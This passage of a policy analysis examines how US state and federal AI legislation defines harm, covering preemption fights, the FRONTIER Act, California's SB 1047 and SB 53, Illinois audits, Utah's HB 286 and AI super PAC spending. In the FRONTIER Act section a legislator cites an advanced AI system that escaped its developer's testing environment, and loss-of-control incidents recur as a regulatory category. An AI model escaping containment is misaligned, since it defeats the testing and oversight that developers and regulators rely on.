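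This evidence does not settle the argument about definitions. Parinandi and colleagues classed a bill as consumer protection if it mentioned protecting people from AI or promoting equal opportunity. This puts rules on transparency and rules on discrimination in the same group, but the difference between them is what Jacobson and colleagues think matters. Parinandi and colleagues also write that Idaho prohibits algorithmic bias in bail decisions, but that prohibition was in the bill as introduced, not in the law.

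States adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared appearing to promote a technology that destroys jobs. However, their inflation figure is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year and could reflect anything else that happened that year. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut legislative sessions short. In some of their models, individual legislators were also more likely to vote yes in bad economic times, which does not fit their explanation well.

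The article reports that votes on AI became more partisan over the period. Its printed formula for party conflict gives zero for both a unanimous vote and a perfect party-line vote. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the trend hard to check. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said the study was already dated. The study had found no sign of states copying their neighbours, but companion-chatbot laws have since spread quickly from state to state.

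For the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, looked for combinations of conditions that accompany many or few AI bills. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, allows several routes to the same result instead of estimating one average effect for each factor. Two combinations went with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high income and a Democratic governor. Three went with few:

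- a Republican-leaning electorate;
- an older population and low income;
- an older population and a Republican governor.

Denford and colleagues infer that some states lack the money and staff to legislate on AI, and that others do not want to. Vermont, which leans Democratic but has an older population, is among the low-activity states, so party alone cannot explain the pattern. But politics mattered more than money for bills that protect individuals.

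The study measures introduced bills, which need only a willing sponsor, so it provides little evidence about why bills pass. It counts 385 bills, far fewer than the 1,208 that MultiState found for 2025 alone. Income is also an indirect measure of a state's capacity to write and enforce rules. Parinandi and colleagues used a more direct measure, an index of legislators' pay, staff and session length, and found no significant link with adopting AI laws. The evidence for party control is therefore stronger than the evidence for capacity.

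Party control and problem definition may also work together, with party control determining whose agreement a sponsor needs and the definition affecting whether the sponsor gets it. Democrats in Colorado could pass an insurance bill about discrimination without Republican votes, and in 2024 the state went on to enact its broad discrimination law. In Idaho, where Republicans dominated the legislature, a bill needed a definition that Republicans would accept.

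### Germany: shared issues, different solutions

Debates in Germany suggest that politicians, companies and the press can agree on which issues AI raises before they agree on what to do. Researchers coded 1,035 statements about AI made between November 2017 and November 2019 in two national newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation. Technology, domestic commerce and education were prominent in all three venues, though the newspapers gave more attention to civil rights and health. As solutions, parliament emphasised investment and information, the consultation emphasised information and regulation, and the newspapers emphasised regulation and action by companies and other private bodies.

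After the government adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018, regulation became more prominent in the newspapers and parliament. Their agendas had begun to converge, which the researchers take as a sign that AI was becoming its own policy area. If it does become one, sponsors will have less freedom to choose which policy area an AI issue belongs to.

The American survey found a similar combination of shared concern and disagreement over tools. But the German categories are broad, so two speakers who both raise "technology" may have opposite views of what is wrong. The venues may also differ because they have different jobs. A parliament votes on budgets, so it will naturally talk about investment. The study did not trace any group moving from one venue to another, so the results do not demonstrate venue shopping.

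### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A better test would compare how the same legislators vote on many bills, including failed ones. In simplified form, estimated separately for each party:

Yes_ib = α_i + β × Bias_b + γ × Burden_b + δ × Private_b + u_ib

Yes_ib is 1 if legislator i votes for bill b and 0 otherwise. α_i is the legislator's general willingness to support AI bills. Bias_b records whether sponsors presented the bill as a remedy for discrimination, Burden_b records how demanding its duties are, and Private_b records whether they fall on private companies. u_ib covers everything else. If β were clearly negative for Republicans, defining the problem as discrimination would be losing Republican votes beyond those lost because of the duties. If β were close to zero, Republicans would be reacting to the duties. Five bills are far too few to estimate β, and in Colorado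 all three features changed at once.

Studying only votes would miss bills that leaders never schedule, so researchers would also have to follow each bill from its first draft and record what sponsors removed. In an experiment, they could send legislators the same draft with different statements of purpose and ask whether they would support it.

Party control and state capacity need separate tests. If party control explains which bills pass, similar bills should start passing or failing when a different party takes over a legislature, no matter how sponsors describe them. If state capacity explains it, a legislature that gains staff should pass more AI laws under the same party, and poorer states should still pass laws that take little money or staff to copy and enforce.

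Republicans controlled eight of the 14 states that passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 as of July, which is evidence against a simple party explanation. Broad discrimination bills made no progress in the same period. This is consistent with legislators being more willing to vote for bills about child safety than bills about racial bias. But chatbot laws also burden far fewer businesses than a discrimination law that covers every employer, lender and landlord, which could also explain the difference.

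## How the fight over federal preemption sorts harms into protected and displaced

Congress can preempt state laws on chatbots, bail software or frontier models, either by passing a valid statute that conflicts with them or by barring states from regulating a whole subject. A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Most of the AI proposals made since 2025 would set ceilings, so their drafters have had to decide which harms states could still regulate. Negotiators usually add an exception to win over someone whose support they need, so the exceptions are good evidence of which definitions of risk had political backing.

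The level of government matters because some definitions of AI risk are easier for states to act on, and others are easier for the federal government. States regulate insurance, most employment disputes and family life, so a state legislator can treat AI risk as unfair premiums or a chatbot that harms a child. Federal officials control classified testing and export rules, which are suited to addressing risks from weapons and cyberattacks. If Congress bars states from regulating a harm but passes no law on it, the legislatures that were readiest to address that harm no longer can.

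### From a blanket moratorium to a list of exceptions

The first proposal, in the 2025 budget bill, was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to use, and it contained no federal safety duties to replace the state laws it blocked.

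Negotiators later cut the period to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, also won exceptions for state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee's large music industry helps explain the second exception. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and in July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it once it was clear it would fail.

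Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November 2025. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. He also criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name, saying it might force models to produce false results.

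The advisers' recommended bill was not to preempt three kinds of state law. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* quotes the list: child safety, AI computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. A fourth item allowed for "other topics". These exceptions applied only to the recommendation to Congress, so they did not limit the task force's lawsuits.

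Even when a federal preemption law exempts a category of harm, the exemption's wording can leave some state protections against that harm exposed. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires break reminders for known minors and a suicide-prevention protocol for users of every age. If a preemption law exempted "child safety protections" and a court read that phrase narrowly, the reminders could remain in force while adults lost the protocol.

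An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needed Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can repeal state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The White House issued a policy framework in March 2026, but the most detailed bill came from two members of the House.

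### The June draft: federal duties for catastrophe

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

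The *Great American AI Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, divides state laws into three groups. The draft bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, preempt two other California laws in whole or part, and preserve laws on the use of AI and general laws on civil rights, labour, privacy, copyright and child sexual abuse material. Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The two differ in what replaces the state law.

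The draft's replacement for the frontier laws was fairly close to the originals, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and much the same casualty and damage figures. Its definition was broader in one respect because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, it did not require the harm to come from a "single incident". Many small frauds involving one model could therefore have added up to the $1 billion threshold.

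The draft offered no such replacement for the other two California laws. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other makes companies with more than a million monthly users watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Under the draft, only frontier developers would have had to publish anything about their models, and a federal agency would have written voluntary standards for marking AI content. Trahan's office defended limiting disclosure to frontier developers by pointing out that California's rule has no size threshold and so applies to start-ups and open-source developers. The cost to them is a reasonable concern, but small developers can train on an artist's work as easily as large ones can.

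DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) confirms that companion-chatbot laws would mostly have survived, because the draft did not cover what happens after a model's deployment. But development and deployment are hard to separate. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires changes to a model's training or testing before release. A state could still tell a company to show users a crisis line, but perhaps not to train the model to stop encouraging self-harm. Duties like those Colorado's 2024 law placed on developers of hiring tools raise the same problem, since a developer may have to examine and document a model before anyone uses it. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also asks where development ends and deployment begins.

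The draft would also have addressed some harms other than catastrophe. An employer planning a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor" would have had to say so in its 60-day notice and estimate the share of job losses due to AI. Criminals who used AI for fraud would have faced higher penalties, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The layoff notice is one of the few proposed duties aimed at job loss, the harm that worries the public most, though it would inform workers without protecting their jobs.

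### Child safety as the price of preemption

Within a week, the White House was discussing a different bargain, offering senators three online-safety measures in return for a three-year block on state AI regulation (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take care to protect minors. The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. The third measure was a federal age-verification requirement. Free-speech groups objected.

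Blackburn led the drafting, and two of the three measures covered the subjects she had tried to exempt from the moratorium a year earlier. In 2025, negotiators had offered to leave the protection of children and performers to the states. Now the White House offered to protect both groups in federal law in exchange for preempting state law on other AI issues. Neither offer covered victims of discrimination. A senator who cared mainly about children could have accepted the trade and believed it addressed AI's worst harm.

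Blackburn's own AI bill took a narrower approach to frontier models. According to a summary from her office, it would have required large developers to manage catastrophic risk and overridden state rules on that subject. A deal based on this bill would have preserved far more state law than one based on a three-year block, so Blackburn's name on both proposals is little guide to which harms would have lost protection.

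### The FRONTIER Act's narrower bar

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. In a release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who had also backed the June draft, cited an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The draft was already seven weeks old, so the escape strengthened the sponsors' case but did not give them the idea for the bill.

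The new bill dropped the general bar on regulating model development. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a ban on new state obligations for AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside auditing and verification of that risk, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules on the use and deployment of AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases. The training-data law that the June draft would have preempted therefore appears safe. The adult provisions of SB 243 also appear safe, because they regulate how companies offer chatbots.

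The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state frontier laws contains. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on that ground, so the bill would allocate authority within the federal government as well as between it and the states.

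A federal law that replaces state laws on the same subject can still cover different companies. The state laws identify large developers by a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on spending, with a threshold of $1 billion on AI development over three years and a much lower revenue threshold of $50 million.

| Company | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act |
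|---|---|---|
| $600 million annual revenue, $700 million spent on AI in three years | Safety framework required | No framework; transparency and incident reports only |
| $100 million annual revenue, $2 billion spent on AI in three years | No framework; transparency and incident reports only | Safety framework and yearly audit required |

The federal test is probably better at identifying well-funded start-ups that build powerful models before they earn much. But the first company would avoid the framework duty, and no state could reimpose it. The sponsors also changed the definition of harm by restoring the words "single incident". However, the bill would make any loss of control reportable, apparently even when nobody is hurt, while California, New York and Illinois require a report of a harmless loss of control only in narrow circumstances.

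Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's remaining preemption and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed its narrower preemption. AVERI is an institute that promotes AI auditing, so it had obvious reasons to like a bill that required audits, but both groups agreed that the bill improved on the June draft.

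### The Senate's turn, and stronger state laws

In September, Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

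The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear which state laws the bill would override. Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Few people would lose protection if the bill displaced only state laws on those risks, but if it displaced state AI laws generally, Congress would be replacing rules on discrimination, chatbots and deepfakes with rules on weapons.

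Revisions in November would instead preserve state laws stronger than the federal standard, making that standard a minimum rather than a maximum. Illinois could keep its yearly audits even if Congress required less, and frontier developers would still have to follow several sets of rules.

The proposals can be compared by asking whether each harm would have had a regulator. A harm falls into a gap if states may not regulate it and no federal duty covers it:

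Gap = Barred ∧ ¬Federal

| Proposal | Federal rules | Left to states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Laws that facilitate AI; in the five-year version, child safety and likeness, with conditions | Most AI-specific rules, including those on discrimination and frontier models |
| Executive order's recommendation, December 2025 | Promised protections for children, copyright, free speech and communities; no duties specified | Child safety, data centres, states' own use of AI | Potentially discrimination and frontier safety |
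| June 2026 draft | Catastrophic risk, AI fraud, layoff notices | Use and deployment, including chatbots; general law | Training-data summaries; compulsory watermarks |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Children online, digital copies of people, age checks | Depends on final text | Potentially discrimination and frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Minors, use and deployment, general law, procurement | Extra safety duties for developers below the federal thresholds |
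| Senate draft, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No text published | Potentially most other AI-specific rules |

When preemption leaves a gap, general laws against discrimination and fraud still apply, but AI-specific duties disappear, such as the duty to tell applicants about the tool or to test it beforehand. Victims often find out that they have a claim because of these duties.

Child safety was protected most reliably, either by an exception or by a federal measure offered in return for preemption. Federal proposals left a gap on catastrophic risk in 2025, but the 2026 drafts made it central. It is therefore both the most preempted harm and the one for which Congress proposed the most demanding duties. The White House's proposals never included a separate exception for discrimination. The House bills covered it under broader protections for general civil-rights law and rules on deployment.

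Some of the exceptions, however, have legal or political explanations that don't depend on a view of harm. States' own purchasing is not a type of injury, and Congress would face constitutional difficulties if it tried to tell states how to run their offices. Republican-controlled states had also passed many of the chatbot laws, so a preemption bill without an exception for children would have overridden the sponsors' own allies. The attention to catastrophic risk may come as much from frontier developers wanting a single set of rules as from the warnings themselves. Still, party and commercial interests do not easily explain why the White House singled out Colorado's discrimination law but spared state data-centre laws that cost AI companies money.

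### Conflicting rules or absent ones

Supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte promises a uniform national standard and "clear rules of the road" for developers. A frontier model is the same product in every state, so one legislature can in practice set rules for companies and users who have no vote there. Some differences between state rules also add paperwork without making anyone safer, such as having to report the same incident to three offices on different deadlines.

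So far the cost of differing state laws on frontier models looks modest, because the three states share their main definitions and a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. The argument for preemption is stronger for hiring, insurance and chatbots, where definitions vary more and the laws cover many small businesses. Yet the House bills would have left those subjects to the states while preempting state laws on frontier models.

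Opponents answer that states are the only governments regulating most AI harms. Congress has set binding rules for private companies on sexual deepfakes but on few other AI harms. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium fails that test completely, and the FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting it. Trahan also faced criticism of the June draft from progressives at home, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

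The sponsors tried to meet this objection by keeping states as enforcers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations, an arrangement Trahan's office compares to the Clean Air Act. State enforcement would matter if federal enforcement were weak, and the federal body chosen to run the June scheme had a budget of only $15 million a year. The draft would have authorised $100 million, but Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

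The three-year limit was another concession, meant to make Congress revisit the subject. DLA Piper notes that the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had then failed to act, states would have regained their powers just as the federal rules disappeared, and companies would have had to adjust twice.

The history of the federal bills is a strong argument against an early ban on state laws. DLA Piper and the Future of Privacy Forum trace the June draft's frontier provisions to California, New York and Illinois. California's governor signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. If the moratorium had passed, Congress would have had no working state model to copy, and Illinois would have had little reason to try mandatory audits. Congress could have written rules from scratch, but it had shown little sign of doing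 so.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which changed the bargaining over preemption but did not end it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Democrats will still need Republican votes for most Senate bills and Trump's signature for any law, and preemption is the concession he has sought most persistently. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still offered competing views of preemption at a debate in early December.

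### Who in the Senate would define the problem

A national standard would also pass through committees, whose chairs decide which harms get time. In the summer of 2026, Cruz cancelled a committee session for amending and voting on bills because he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. He prioritized a present harm, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

Several Democrats have proposed a new committee instead. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado made the same request on 19 November in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and stronger oversight by existing committees (Giella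 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

The proposals give the new body different problems to address. The letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) mentions lost entry-level jobs, energy bills, water, inequality, cyberattacks, biological risks and AI that improves itself beyond human control. It does not mention discrimination, deepfakes or chatbots that harm children, although Hickenlooper's own state passed the country's best-known AI discrimination law. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the Office of Senator Gallego, has a longer list that includes children, privacy, civil rights and elections. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, bases its case on one danger, the automation of AI research.

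A select committee could consider harms that cross existing committee boundaries, such as those from a model that is at once a cyber weapon, an employer's tool and a child's companion. It could also end up only holding hearings while older committees keep control of the bills. Hickenlooper wants it to have "power and resources" and to complement those committees, which leaves open whether it could write legislation.

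Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, have both objected to the idea. They seldom agree on technology policy, but each leads his party on a powerful committee, Cruz on Commerce and Wyden on Finance. Commerce oversees the government's AI safety researchers, so a new panel with real authority would probably take work from it. Opposition from both parties would make sense if jurisdiction mattered more here than beliefs about AI, though senators can also sincerely think another committee would slow things down.

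Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that openness matters more than which committee is in charge. They blame Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's AI work in off-the-record meetings in 2023, when he was majority leader. More than half of the voters in the November midterms told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Closed meetings would prevent those voters from seeing which harms senators had agreed to protect people against and which protections they had traded away.

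## How coalitions form around a definition of risk

Whichever committee hears an AI bill, its sponsor needs allies, and allies have conditions. Suppose each member of a coalition will accept some versions of a bill and refuse others. If A₁ is the set of versions that the first member accepts, A₂ the second member's set, and so on, the coalition can support only a text that lies in all the sets at once:

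Text ∈ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

A new member may bring votes, money or expertise, but can't widen the range of bills that the whole coalition would accept. If a company refuses any liability for harm, the sponsor can't include liability and keep the company's support. Members judge each bill as a whole, so they can still accept a clause they dislike in return for one they want. A governor with a veto also has a range of acceptable bills, even without joining the coalition.

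### SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier bills, and the same party controlled the legislature both times. Party control therefore can't explain why one failed and the other became law.

The sponsors of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and the youth group Encode Justice. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments, while OpenAI and Meta opposed it. In all, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. They included the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which said liability would stifle "Little Tech". Some opponents claimed that developers could go to jail if others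 misused their products, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading.

Wiener tried to present the bill's harms as current rather than future ones. "It's not science fiction at all," he told KQED, saying that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that large models could make this easier.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)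 reported. This second objection is close to the approach of Colorado's discrimination law and the EU's original proposal, in which risk depends on use.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a policy framework. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticised SB 1047. The group's report recommended targeted transparency and whistleblower protection. These recommendations clearly shaped SB 53, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

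| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Attorney general could hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | No new liability for harm; penalties for breaking the act's own rules |
| Testing and control | Ability to shut a model down; yearly outside audits | Neither; developers describe their own risk assessments and any outside evaluation |
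| Transparency | Safety plan filed with the attorney general and published with redactions | Published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports |
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, plus other grave harms of similar severity | Fixed casualty and damage thresholds; no general category; loss of control named |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

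The definition of harm changed least between SB 1047 and SB 53. Both bills covered much the same routes to catastrophe. SB 53 specified a number of casualties, doubled the damage threshold and dropped the open-ended category. These changes made its scope narrower and more certain, but it still defines the danger as catastrophe. The sponsors conceded much more on what developers must do about that danger. California's companion-chatbot law similarly kept its definition of harm but lost its audit requirement.

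Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain well why he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and applies regardless of where people use them. Its fuller duties also depend on a revenue test, which makes it narrower in the respect he had criticised. In his defence, a partial law may be less misleading if it only requires disclosure. Still, the removal of liability and the softer opposition that followed seem to explain the signing better than his objection about small models does.

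The order of events suggests that opponents changed the text first and the coalition changed afterwards. After the veto, Wiener wrote a bill without liability, and ended one social-media message about it with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Anthropic endorsed the bill later, in September 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that the company called the approach "trust but verify". The endorsement cannot have caused Wiener's earlier concession, although he may have made it in the hope of winning such support.

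The new text changed the coalition. Transformer points out that most of the companies covered already published safety policies and descriptions of their models, though inconsistently, so the main change for them was that they would have to follow their own policies. Opponents who had attacked liability had to find other complaints. Bargaining continued, and San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators cut the maximum fine for the most serious events from $10 million to $1 million.

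The size of the potential opposition also matters. MultiState (2025) found a dozen frontier AI safety bills in nine states that year, compared with 33 broad consumer-protection bills similar to Colorado's law. Of the two kinds, only frontier bills became law that year. A frontier bill burdens a handful of developers, some of which may support it, while a discrimination bill covers many businesses, which have trade associations in every state capital. The frontier bill can therefore be easier to pass even if legislators don't consider catastrophe more serious than discrimination.

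### An alliance that only had to say no

The opponents of the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws had less in common than the supporters of SB 53. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, asked Congress to reject the moratorium. So did child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media and AI safety groups such as Encode. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it publicly.

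These groups could all support having no federal text at all without agreeing on what was wrong with AI. An attorney general might object to losing enforcement powers, a parents' group to losing chatbot rules, and a safety group to losing SB 1047's successors. The alliance was therefore broader than one built on shared beliefs, which is the kind Sabatier's framework describes.

The coalition has partly survived. On 16 June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the House's June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court to get state laws struck down. That argument appeals to people with quite different fears about AI because it concerns the states' power to act on any of those fears.

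An alliance of this kind is vulnerable to an offer that satisfies only some of its members. The White House made one such offer when it proposed to trade children's online-safety laws for preemption. The opposite bargain could tempt safety groups. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who considers AI an extinction risk, opposes federal preemption on frontier models but is open to it for state laws on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. A parent who campaigned against the moratorium would probably want to keep those state laws.

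### OpenAI and the Illinois audits

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. The Illinois bill was weaker than SB 1047 on liability but stricter than SB 53, because it required yearly independent audits. The weaker liability provisions therefore explain only part of OpenAI's change of position.

Complying with one more law had also become easier. OpenAI already had to comply with California's law, and New York had adopted the same definitions, so the company had to do most of what Illinois asked for anyway. Supporting the bill also helped establish those definitions as the national standard and gave OpenAI some influence over the audit rules. Self-interest explains a company changing sides as its circumstances change better than belief does, though OpenAI's leaders may also have become more worried as their models improved.

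*Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that SB 315 passed with broad support. The remaining opposition came from smaller companies. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, told The Center Square that everything in the bill except the audits was "defensible and very close" to SB 53. He also complained that large AI companies were in effect regulating themselves, according to *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026). A year and a half earlier, start-up investors and OpenAI had been on the same side.

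### Researchers on ethics and on safety

Cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers has been uneven, and two episodes gave the ethics side little reason to trust an alliance. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied that it distracted from harms companies were already causing. The EU's code of practice later gave safety researchers most of what they wanted but dropped the compulsory assessment of discrimination that civil-society groups had sought.

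The two sides cooperate more easily on methods of oversight than on which harm to put first. Both can use outside audits, incident reports and protection for employees who speak out. But a statute has to specify what an auditor looks for. An auditor under Illinois law checks whether a developer follows its plan for catastrophic risk, while an auditor under California's 2026 chatbot law examines child safety. Neither would have to test a hiring tool for racial bias. Supporters of auditing can therefore pass a law together that leaves out one side's main concern.

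Liability could be a better basis for an alliance, since people harmed by biased systems and people harmed by dangerous ones might sue under the same rules. It is also the provision that SB 53 gave up to win over industry.

### The Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, tried to combine two definitions of risk in one bill, HB 286. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California and would have required large developers to publish a safety plan. Developers would also have needed a child-protection plan if they ran a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill would have given developers 15 days to report safety incidents and whistleblowers a right to sue.

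The combination seemed to work at first, and a House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". The bill died in the Senate.

Broadband Breakfast concludes that the White House helped stop the bill. The timing supports that, but senators may have had other objections, and many bills fail in their second chamber without any such letter. If the letter was decisive, the definition of the problem mattered less than who opposed the bill. Child safety had broad support in Republican states, but adding it to a frontier bill did not overcome the opposition of a Republican president who wanted no state rules on frontier AI. The word "unfixable" suggests that no amendment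 would have met the administration's objection.

Fiefia, a former sales manager at Google, beat a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in the state Senate primary on 23 June that year. White House opposition evidently did not ruin Fiefia's chances with Republican primary voters. The result does not prove that they voted on AI, since local issues and the candidates themselves can decide a state primary.

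Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, later called for some of the same measures. In *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, Gehrke (2026) reported in September that Cox wanted mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection, and urged Congress to create a national framework. Utah Republicans were therefore closer to California Democrats than to Republicans in Washington on what developers should disclose. Party control alone would have predicted the bill's failure but not its unanimous committee vote.

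### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies, executives and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks spent the most.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
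| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Significant backing from Anthropic; Amodei gave $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

Most of these figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The figure for Amodei's donation comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records for The Intercept. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections.

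The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. A tracker cited by Stan, which counted spending rather than donations, found that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The networks also spent on state elections, as Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

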